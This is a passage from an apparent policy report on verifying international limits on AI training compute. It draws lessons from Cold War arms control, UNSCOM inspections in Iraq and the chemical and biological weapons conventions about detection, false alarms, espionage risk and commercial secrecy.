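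SIPRI describes critics of this reasoning who thought every violation mattered, however small, because it showed whether the other side kept its word. Others assumed the Soviet Union was cheating and wanted proof that it was not. Their slogan was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true by definition, even if the Soviets had hidden nothing, so no monitoring system could satisfy these critics.

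The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted provisions that would detect threatening violations in time and also make ambiguous situations less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the new standard as stricter and as emphasizing on-site inspection.

By the time the administration had a treaty to defend, its definition of effective verification was nearly the same as Brown's. In a December 1987 speech on the INF Treaty, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze said that effective verification meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections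 anywhere, at any time, offered hope of ruling that out, and the United States had by then abandoned them. But a hidden missile would be of little military use, because the Soviet Union could not test it, train troops to operate it or maintain bases for it without the United States noticing.

American law gives this judgement to political officials. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*, the Secretary of State reports to Congress on how far an agreement can be verified. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) says that a treaty goes to the Senate with a formal verification assessment, and that senators will probably also see a separate one from the intelligence agencies. The Senate then votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate approved the New START treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after some critics had said that the monitoring would tell the United States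 too little about Russian forces and others that it would tell Russia too much about American ones.

Officials can also press for changes to intelligence assessments. SIPRI reports that, according to a former National Security Council analyst, staff had to adjust estimates of Soviet submarine production during SALT I until the Soviet proposals fell in the middle of the range. In 1988, according to a New York City Tribune clipping in the CIA file, unnamed sources said that the defence secretary had asked the head of military intelligence to lower an estimate of the Soviet SS-20 force. In both accounts the pressure favoured a treaty, so supporters as well as opponents may have distorted the evidence.

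SIPRI found no Soviet attempt to define the minimum monitoring a treaty needed. The principles Soviet officials published mainly set limits on how much monitoring they would allow.

### What "stricter" means

A demand for stricter verification can concern the procedures or the results they should achieve. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), for example, compare treaties by their procedures: how many inspection mechanisms they have, how deep the access goes, who inspects, and whether inspections are automatic or on request. A government may also specify the results it wants: how small a violation the procedures should catch, with what probability, how quickly, across how much of the relevant hardware, and with how few false alarms.

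How large a violation must be to matter depends partly on how it is presented. SIPRI discusses a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, which supporters considered adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production exceeding 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That threshold sounds cautious as a percentage, since 1 per cent a year would hardly change the balance between the superpowers. But 1 per cent of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Brown expected a president who called that adequate verification to end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

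How much certainty is enough also depends on who is cheating. The New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* argues that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, material for another 30 would not completely upset the strategic balance. Material for one or two would matter a great deal in a country that had none.

SIPRI contrasts a government that wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation with one that thinks a 30 per cent chance would deter a cheat. In the test-ban calculation above, 20 inspections give about the higher probability and three give about the lower. The higher figure suits a state that mainly wants to know what its rival is doing, while the lower one may be enough if getting caught would have severe consequences.

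Coverage figures can mislead for the same reason as stockpile percentages. Even if monitors accounted for 99 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, a state that gathered the remaining 200,000 or so at one site could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, at the chip speed used in the next example. A 90 per cent chance of detection at monitored sites would not apply to those chips.

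### How long a hidden run takes

Chips fall short of their full speed because they spend part of a real run waiting for data and for one another. Suppose that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a fifth of an H100's full speed. Dividing the size of a run by the combined speed of the chips gives its length, shown here for sizes within the range of current proposals:

| Size of run (operations) | 5,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
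|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 58 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 579 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ | 16 years | 579 days | 58 days |

Brown's double bind applies to AI because making a secret site larger speeds up the work but also makes the site easier to find. The bind looks fairly strong for a run of 10²⁷ operations. It is weaker at 10²⁶, because 50,000 chips could finish the run in two months, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of that size.

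Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden site. They would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding the 5,000-chip site before it finished a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only an 18 per cent chance of finding the 50,000-chip site. The larger site should be easier to spot, so the real difference would be smaller, but the agencies would need about a 65 per cent chance each month of finding it to reach the same 87 per cent.

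The two governments would also need time to act after discovering a site. If they took 60 days to arrange an inspection and argue about the result, they could not stop the 58-day run even if they had discovered the site on the day the run began.

### Why late detection may be worth little

Nitze could tolerate a few hidden missiles because they would have been nearly useless without testing, training and bases. A finished AI model would still be useful if hidden, because its owner can copy the weights to other computers and use them in data centres already running permitted work. Destroying the chips that trained the model would not remove it, so Daley considers detection at this stage too late to serve as a warning.

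Detecting a violation late still has some value. The other governments learn what they now have to compete with, and the prospect of eventual exposure may deter a state that would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed. Late detection is least useful when governments fear that cheating could produce a lasting, decisive lead, because a state that already has that lead when it is caught may not care about the penalty.

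The monitoring state wants reports during a training run and inspections within days. The monitored state would rather wait, even if it is complying, because a rival learns less about its current projects from last year's records, and because it needs time to remove or cover unrelated secrets before inspectors arrive. Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a state is delaying for these reasons or to hide a violation.

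How much reporting delay is safe depends on how quickly a site could finish a run. A week's delay would cover about 1 per cent of a 579-day run, 12 per cent of a 58-day run and all of a six-day run. Negotiators could therefore let small clusters report monthly and require the largest to report almost continuously. But the largest clusters are also where a government is most likely to have something to hide.

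### False alarms

More sensitive monitoring catches more cheating but also flags more innocent activity. Suppose a secretariat carries out 1,000 checks a year, and one of the cases it checks is a real violation. If a check sets off an alarm in 1 per cent of innocent cases and 90 per cent of violations, the 999 innocent cases produce about ten alarms a year on average and the violation produces 0.9, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

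Making the checks more sensitive would barely increase the share of alarms that are genuine. If they caught the violation 99 per cent of the time, one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to nearly one in two.

Following up each alarm with a second, independent check of the same quality would also improve the odds. About 89 per cent of the cases flagged by both checks would be genuine. But the chance of catching the violation would fall to 81 per cent, and the inspected countries would have to accept about eleven follow-up visits a year, nearly all of them to sites with no violation. In the test-ban talks, inspections were meant to provide this second check on unexplained tremors, and the Soviet Union refused to allow more than three a year.

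A false alarm can still do damage. SIPRI argues that when governments already presume guilt, clearing up an ambiguous incident never quite removes their suspicion. It also shows that the same statistical evidence can appear to confirm either compliance or cheating, depending on which the analyst assumed at the start.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement, or officials who must consent to it, use that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI could speed up the cycle, because better analysis tools let a rival infer more from the same data, and more efficient algorithms make an agreed threshold out of date.

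Soviet and American history both provide strong evidence for the first step. Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections because they might expose weakness, and the Reagan administration dropped its proposal for inspections anywhere, at any time, because the United States would have had to accept them too.

The second step depends on what a state can learn without the other's help. Monitors could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad, so limited access left little doubt about them. Limited access would probably leave a lot of doubt about training runs, because satellites cannot show what chips are computing. More access may not remove the doubt either. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not another. Both workers produced the same amount, yet almost all the supervisors judged the unwatched one more trustworthy, apparently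 because the other might have worked only because of the supervision. The result may not apply to governments, but it is a reason to doubt that inspections automatically build trust.

The third step fits the record least well. Opponents of the test ban demanded stricter verification, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. But the official American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three at most and for a time none. In the INF talks, the United States also ended up asking for less than it had at first. Opponents influenced these negotiations mainly through the threat of defeat in the Senate, and a president who wanted an agreement could still lower the standard. The loop is therefore better understood as a pressure on negotiators than as a process that runs by itself.

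Verification can also change political attitudes. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification of two older treaties on underground explosions. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) found that the talks produced new monitoring procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but that participants also misused technical arguments for political ends. Relations between the two countries were improving by the end of the decade, so the procedures probably explain only part of the change in attitudes.

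### Can the loop be slowed?

Daley expects to slow the loop but not to break it. Daley's first remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to separate the fact of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. This directly addresses the fear of spying. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that this does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. No such design could control what intelligence agencies infer by combining the results with other information.

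Another remedy is to test doubts before opponents can exploit them. Independent teams would try to evade the monitoring under conditions agreed in advance, disclose their funding, and publish their conclusions and margins of error without revealing how to cheat. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the secret parts. Harack and colleagues similarly make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics when they assess possible agreements. That gives critics less to attack, but a regime designed to work under those assumptions is likely to need more monitoring.

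Daley also wants the two countries to start joint technical tests before they settle their negotiating positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the comprehensive test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and proposes short, repeated rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises.

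The 1958 Geneva conference is a closer parallel because it took only one summer. The day after the scientists finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. But the report did not settle who would control the inspections, and misleading new data soon weakened confidence in its conclusions. Joint testing could give an AI agreement a similar start, but it would need regular updates, and governments would still have to decide who could order an inspection.

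Daley proposes monitoring during training, fast challenges to suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Gradual penalties would suit a system with many false alarms, because a government could respond to weak evidence without abandoning the agreement. Monitoring during training is harder to reconcile with filterability, because a steady flow of reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are, even if each report contained very little.

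Daley's proposals would also require new demands for access to be based on tested evidence. Negotiators could write that rule into the agreement and apply it to the secretariat, but not to the US Senate, which can reject an agreement for any reason.

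## What could inspectors and sensors reveal to a rival's intelligence services?

Under the reference agreement, monitors need to know how much computation each large site performs. To find out, they have to collect information about where the site is, how it works and who uses it, and much of that would interest a military planner.

Most obviously, inspectors and sensors could reveal where sites are. Besides guiding a military attack, this information could help somebody plan a cyberattack in peacetime, as Harack and colleagues note. Satellites already show the largest sites, so declaring them reveals little. A government reveals more if it declares its small sites, or if its records show which well-known buildings are used for intelligence work.

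Inspectors would also learn a data center's internal layout. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a check from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors examine a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Inspectors who did this would also learn where the power comes in and which pipes cool which halls. Similarly, engineers need a map of a network to attach monitoring devices to it, and a hacker who obtained the map could see which connections matter most.

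Records kept over time show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. If operators move 50,000 chips from commercial work to a government task during a crisis, time-stamped logs show how long the move took and what delayed it. The records may also reveal weakness. Harack and colleagues mention that monitoring could expose a state that has been bluffing about its power.

### How harmless records combine

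Suppose satellite photographs of a site's cooling equipment suggest that it holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the operator reports that 70,000 of them are doing commercial work. The other 30,000 could be idle, broken or working for the government. If electricity records show the site running at full power day and night, they are probably not idle. If the operator is also advertising nearby for engineers with security clearances, classified work becomes the most likely explanation.

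This subtraction would be unreliable with photographs alone. If the chip count were off by a factor of 1.4, as Epoch AI's power estimates can be, the remainder could be from about 1,000 to 70,000 chips. An exact chip inventory, which an agreement would probably require, would remove most of that uncertainty.

Declaring a training run also reveals its schedule. At the chip speed used earlier, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A rival that knows the start date can estimate when the model will be ready and plan a competing release or an attempt to steal the weights. If the run takes 40 days, the rival learns that the chips did about 28 per cent less useful work per day than expected, perhaps because the hardware kept failing.

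Sensors reveal more when they take measurements more often. Harack and colleagues warn that someone who samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip, even if it has security features to protect that data. Averages over longer periods are safer, but analysts can still use them to estimate how much computing took place and sometimes what kind.

Monitors would need to combine sources in the same way to catch a cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that an AI data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws a steady load around the clock, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137. Cooling towers are unusual only on small buildings, because 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Together, a steady load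 of 10 megawatts and a row of cooling towers at a building of about 2,000 square metres would strongly suggest a data centre. This method of finding undeclared sites works equally well for choosing targets.

Intelligence agencies can do much of this without an agreement. What an agreement adds is exact figures, dates and regular updates.

### Inspections in Iraq

A well-documented case of a state using inspections to spy took place in Iraq in the 1990s. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq carried the burden of proof. It had to declare its weapons programmes in full and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary, and the Council tied the lifting of sanctions to its compliance.

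Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and exposed it. But the regime also feared for its survival, because the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hold serious weapons work. Inspectors could not check the office or the palaces without learning how he protected himself. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

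American intelligence services did use the inspections to spy on Iraq. They turned part of UNSCOM's camera system into a listening device, as Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links. Aircraft and satellites could hardly pick up these links because they used narrow beams between hilltops.

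Most of what they heard was ordinary military traffic unrelated to banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, the United States did not tell UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, but the CIA did tell their American deputy.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation that intercepted the radio messages Iraqis used to coordinate hiding things from inspectors. The Arms Control Association cites a report that the United States gave UNSCOM the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament and withheld the rest.

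The US government confirmed this second operation in January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' mission. The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed sources and from documents describing the operation. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. But when Gellman asked the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department about it, their spokesmen declined to repeat earlier categorical denials.

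It is less clear whether the inspections helped the plots against Saddam. The eavesdroppers tracked his movements, but *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) could not establish whether the aim was to overthrow him. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said a team including nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News noted a report that Ritter did not offer proof of all his claims.

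UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq then banned inspections. Stories about the spying appeared within weeks, and Gellman concluded that the deceptions had helped destroy the commission. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments.

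By then Iraq had suspended its banned programmes. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), the inspectors had largely disarmed the country, but American analysts had come to assume that the regime hid things because it still had banned weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

Scholars disagree about why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. An older explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons, but Coe and Vaynman, following Koblentz, say that no evidence supports it. The *International Security* article *Cheater's Dilemma* treats Iraq's leaders as cheats caught in a dilemma they had created. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the regime's security fears, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war. That seems too strong, because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes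 once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist inspections.

A State Department spokesman told Gellman that Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. The United States and China could each expel the other's monitors, so a spying scandal would do more harm to the country that spied. But the relay stations closely resemble some of the equipment proposed for AI data centres, where one side might supply a device that sends out data from the other's premises. If Gellman's sources and Ekeus are both right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled the relays without recognising the antennas, so letting the host examine a device may not be enough to detect spying.

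### When better monitoring means better spying

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that three factors determine whether a new monitoring technology makes agreements easier or harder to reach:

- **Unilateral monitoring.** If a state can see more without the other's help, it needs less access, and agreement becomes easier.
- **Demonstrable control.** The more firmly the two sides can limit what a device collects, and prove it afterwards, the less the monitored state has to fear.
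- **Concealment.** Better ways of hiding violations increase the need for inspections. Better ways of hiding unrelated secrets make inspections safer. Vaynman suspects that most new methods would do both.

Small satellites are a good option because they improve unilateral monitoring and need no one's permission. Drones flown with the host's permission are a worse option because they can leave the agreed route and it is hard to prove what they recorded. Piloted flights have also caused disputes. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors, but the United States left it in November 2020 after a political debate in which critics said Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. Many experts were sceptical of that claim.

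Vaynman's assessment of AI in monitoring is mostly negative because the monitored state cannot tell what its rival will infer from the data. AI does help with unilateral monitoring, because intelligence agencies collect far more images than their analysts can look at, so agreements that need no inspections should become easier. Under cooperative monitoring, a state could try to reassure the other side by showing how its AI tools work, but this might expose algorithms with other military uses, and even the designers of neural networks cannot fully explain what the networks have learned. AI can also help a cheating state produce fake images or alter real objects to fool image-recognition software.

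This forecast dates from 2021, and AI has improved a great deal since. Vaynman also saw AI's unpredictable errors as a drawback for monitoring, and these are probably a smaller obstacle now. The fear of what a rival might infer should be greater, because a shortage of analysts used to keep some secrets safe. Agencies can also store inspection records and analyse them again with better tools, so a government has to guess what today's data might reveal in ten years.

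Vaynman expects that states may keep relying on cameras and human inspectors because everyone understands what they can see, rather than because they detect violations especially well. Another suggestion is for rival states to build specialised AI tools together from the start. This would help them trust the tools, but either side could still feed the results into its own secret systems. Joint development would protect secrets only if the raw data never left the shared tools, which depends on the privacy-preserving tests discussed later.

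### Should military data centres be exempt?

A government could avoid much of this exposure by leaving classified data centres out of the agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. According to Coe and Vaynman, it allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They think access to the bases would have given the United States targeting information, and that a deal with perfect transparency might have been impossible.

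The exemption was easier to accept because Iran would still have needed nuclear material from the monitored plants, or from a secret one. A classified AI data centre may need nothing more from the civilian sector once it has its chips, data and staff, so it could carry out an entire undeclared training run. The government could also move commercial projects there and call them military.

One compromise would be to cap the number of exempt chips. Going by the run lengths given earlier, a cap of 5,000 chips would be reasonably safe only if the agreement set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations or more. The cap would reveal roughly how much classified computing each side wanted. Monitors would also have to check that each side kept to it, preferably without visiting the exempt sites. They could count new chips by tracking them from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible while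 so few firms make them. Older chips would be harder to count.

Including military sites would close the gap, but armies and intelligence agencies might then oppose the whole agreement. Governments could make inclusion easier to accept by separating civilian AI from military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off military installations, where inspections are more likely to leak sensitive information. Harack and colleagues give similar advice, which governments could follow now, before any negotiations. This would not protect classified work that shares chips with commercial customers, and if that work moved elsewhere, the military could lose access to the largest clusters.

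### Monitored data centres in hidden places

Harack and colleagues describe a way to include military computing without revealing where it is. At a shared facility, engineers from both sides would inspect a small data centre built inside an ordinary shipping container, seal it, and fit sensors to detect tampering. Its owner could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending data about its condition and activity through the owner's network, which would disguise its location. If contact failed for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

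A container's sensors could reveal its location. A rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and note exactly when the sensors registered it. The delay would show how far away the container was, and a few such events in different places would be enough to find it. Shielding, less precise sensors, and keeping the raw readings inside a system that releases only agreed results would all help, but Harack and colleagues do not expect any of these protections to be perfect.

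Repairs are another problem. Nobody could open a container without taking it back to the shared facility, so the owner would need spare capacity to cover broken chips. Each container would hold only about 100 H100-equivalents, so a military that wanted 10,000 would need a hundred containers, each with its own power and cooling. An owner who could link all hundred efficiently could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, so monitors would have to watch the connections between containers.

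To limit that risk, the two sides could allow containers to run finished models but not to train new ones, and keep major training in large data centres at known locations. According to Harack and colleagues, this would also give a rival less to gain by striking first, because a state that left the agreement would expose its training sites to attack but keep some of its hidden computing.

They call the idea highly speculative. It may also fail in a crisis, when it matters most, because an army might cut the connection for fear of being located, and the other side could not tell this from the start of a violation. Monitored containers also would not prove that a state had no unmonitored ones.

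### The accuser's problem

The more sites an agreement leaves hidden or exempt, the more each side has to rely on espionage to catch cheating. But a public accusation can expose the source, a problem that the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. According to Vaynman's summary of their work, states also hesitate to accuse because the exposure might deprive them of a future military advantage. Coe and Vaynman also warn that public evidence of cheating can weaken other states' reasons to comply.

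Suppose an informant tells a government about a rival's secret training run. If the government publishes the run's size and start date, the accused state can list the few people who knew both. If the government publishes nothing, other countries have to take its word. That became harder after American agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, a conclusion that Coe and Vaynman say was based almost entirely on presumption.

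Exposing a method can do more damage than losing one informant. In 1979 the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American spy satellites, and congressional leaders questioned whether the satellites could still reliably verify the new SALT II agreement. Vaynman sees commercial satellites as a partial solution, because a government can discover a violation with secret equipment and then prove it with pictures anyone can buy. Such pictures could reveal an undeclared building but not an undeclared training run inside a declared one. The accused state could also publish fake images in its defence, and its accuser might have to reveal more secrets to discredit them.

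An international body could help by receiving the evidence in confidence, comparing it with the accused state's declarations, sending inspectors to the site, and publishing only what the inspectors found. If it also carried out frequent random inspections, a visit prompted by a tip would stand out less. Governments will sometimes share intelligence on these terms, as the United States did when it gave intercepts to UNSCOM.

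These cases also show the limits of relying on intelligence from governments. The United States chose what to pass on, and an international body cannot know what a government has held back or slanted. The body's staff come from member states, some of which may want the secrets for themselves. Governments asked to impose penalties may refuse to act on evidence they cannot see. Inspectors may arrive after the training run has finished and its operators have erased the records. The original intelligence would then be the only proof, and the government that supplied it would again have to choose between exposing its source and letting the violation pass.

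## What would companies have to disclose?

Companies would supply most of the records behind an AI agreement, and they worry about competitors as well as foreign spies. Under the reference agreement, monitors would mainly want to know how many chips each large site ran, for how long and for whom. Most of a laboratory's valuable secrets lie elsewhere, as a rough ranking shows (1 is the highest):

| What firms guard | Monitor's need | Cost of a leak | Reason |
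|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 1 | 5 | They show who used the chips, but customers may leave if the records leak |
| Expansion plans | 2 | 6 | They keep chip counts up to date, and construction soon reveals them anyway |
| Chip designs | 3 | 3 | Monitors need them only if chips report on their own activity |
| Training methods | 4 | 2 | They may explain an odd-looking run, but they teach rivals to build better models |
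| Training data | 5 | 4 | Its size may help check a declaration, but its content rarely would |
| Model weights | 6 | 1 | They add almost nothing to a count of operations, and a copy is the finished product |

The order would change if an agreement limited what models can do. Testers would then have to run the model, which is risky even if they never copy the weights, because they could use its answers to train another model. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers would add about seven months to the American lead.

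Disclosing only the total number of operations used in training would reveal much less. For a standard language model, that total is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore produce a model with 830 billion weights from 20 trillion fragments, or one twice as large from half as much data. But anyone who also learned the amount of data could work out the size of the model.

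### How the chemical industry came to accept inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. For example, thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink, can be turned into mustard agent in a single step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

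Some American chemical companies lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. But by 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a global ban, the industry no longer made the weapons. It had also seen the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam, and it preferred to help write the rules rather than leave them to others.

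Under the treaty, most companies disclose very little. In the late 1990s American officials expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations. Over 90 per cent would complete only a short form giving the site's location and a broad range for its output, and would not have to name the chemicals they made. About 140 firms handled chemicals of greater concern and had to report more. Some 200 facilities were subject to both reporting and inspection, and officials expected about 40 routine inspections a year.

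The treaty also limits the inspections. At plants making chemicals on the second of its three lists, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and stay for at most 96 hours. At plants on the third list, they give five days' notice and stay for one day. No plant on either list has to accept more than two routine inspections a year.

Before a routine inspection, a company can negotiate a "facility agreement" that sets out where inspectors may go and what they may see. William Reinsch, a US Commerce Department official, described the process at an April 1997 Senate hearing, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Officials would ask the company which rooms and procedures it wanted to keep private, then write the agreement to keep inspectors away from them. In a challenge inspection, officials would manage access on the spot so that inspectors saw only what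 was relevant to the suspected violation.

Other rules govern how the information is handled afterwards. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the part of the treaty that binds the inspecting organisation, allows photographs and plans of a plant to be kept locked up there. Companies also report to their own government first. Perry Robinson (1998) explains in *The CWC Verification Regime* that negotiators chose this arrangement so that company secrets would face the same risk as in other dealings with government.

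Chemical companies tested the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) before they endorsed them. FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet, reports seven full trial inspections at chemical sites. The trials seem to have changed minds. In 1989 Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the industry's work on the treaty, warned that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997, according to the head of the manufacturers' association, Carpenter was a strong advocate of the treaty.

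The companies also had a financial reason to support the treaty, because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The association told senators that $500–600 million a year in American chemical trade was at risk. That figure deserves some caution, because the association had earlier described a similar sum as exports alone and had to correct itself under questioning. But the industry would clearly have lost some trade if the United States had stayed out.

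Kathleen Bailey, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was not convinced. She told the hearing about a mock inspection in which samples taken outside a rocket-propellant building revealed the ingredients and details of the manufacturing process, all of which were classified. Covering up equipment inside the building would not have prevented this. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had procedures for controlling the instruments, but Bailey answered that an inspector could secretly collect a sample and analyse it elsewhere.

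This objection applied mainly to challenge inspections, and it remains unsettled because no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The record on routine inspections is better. ICCA (2023), the international federation of chemical industry associations, still declared its "steadfast and continuing support". The industry would probably have complained if it had lost many secrets, though its support does not prove that none leaked.

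Governments were sometimes more nervous about inspections than the companies were. In 1991 the chemical industry proposed random inspections of any plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients, partly to spread the burden beyond Western countries. The United States first favoured the idea, then pressed for a narrower version because the inspections would have reached sensitive military sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often talked about trade secrets when military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem.

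### Why the biological protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft and said that no amendment could save it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the negotiations broke down that summer.

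One of Mahley's objections was that inspectors could learn trade secrets. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues that a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and that the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. A company would have to hide many innocent-looking things, and could never be sure that inspectors had not inferred what it hid. Hiding them could also look suspicious, and a competitor or hostile government could use that suspicion to damage the company.

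The drug industry had similar fears. In 1998 its American trade association, PhRMA, warned that inspections could expose companies' secrets and damage their reputations. Woollett, in *Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes a 1999 bill in Congress stating that a single bacterial strain could represent a large share of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions. A badly handled visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had already made companies wary.

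Yet PhRMA and the main biotechnology association had both supported the CWC, which already covered parts of their industry, so they were not objecting to all international inspection.

Mahley gave more weight to the argument that the protocol would not work. Chemical weapons ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and economics limits the number of such plants. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

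Biodefence was another obstacle. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and research on defending against a pathogen can look like research on using it. Full declarations would have exposed weak points in American defences, but exemptions would have let a cheating country hide weapons work. The Pentagon and the CIA also had secret biodefence projects to protect.

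The talks were also in trouble over trade. The Acronym Institute described export controls as the most controversial topic. Some delegations wanted Western countries to dissolve the Australia Group, an informal arrangement for restricting exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. One delegation wanted to delete the references to confidential business information, saying that only a few advanced countries cared about it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*, hard-line non-aligned states were no more eager for a protocol than the United States was, so the talks might well have failed without Mahley's speech.

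### How much did trade secrets matter?

Concerns about proprietary information explain at most part of the American rejection of the protocol, although Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to them when drawing lessons for AI. In 2009 the Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol, arguing that it would not achieve meaningful verification. The research group VERTIC, in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), points out that officials did not mention the loss of commercial information this time. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, dropping that objection should have changed the policy.

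People in the industry also disagreed about whether inspections would reveal trade secrets. In the same collection, the weapons specialist Amy Smithson describes a group of veteran drug-industry scientists who thought inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant without learning such secrets. The scientists were used to inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, who can arrive unannounced, look anywhere and stay as long as they like. They gave the 2001 draft a "D" because they thought its inspections were too short and its inspection teams too small.

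These scientists did not share the trade association's interests, but nobody tested their plan. Actual trials produced conflicting results. Two American trials in the mid-1990s found that losing information was a problem, while British trials found that managed access could deal with it. A team of foreign inspectors would also worry a company more than a domestic regulator does.

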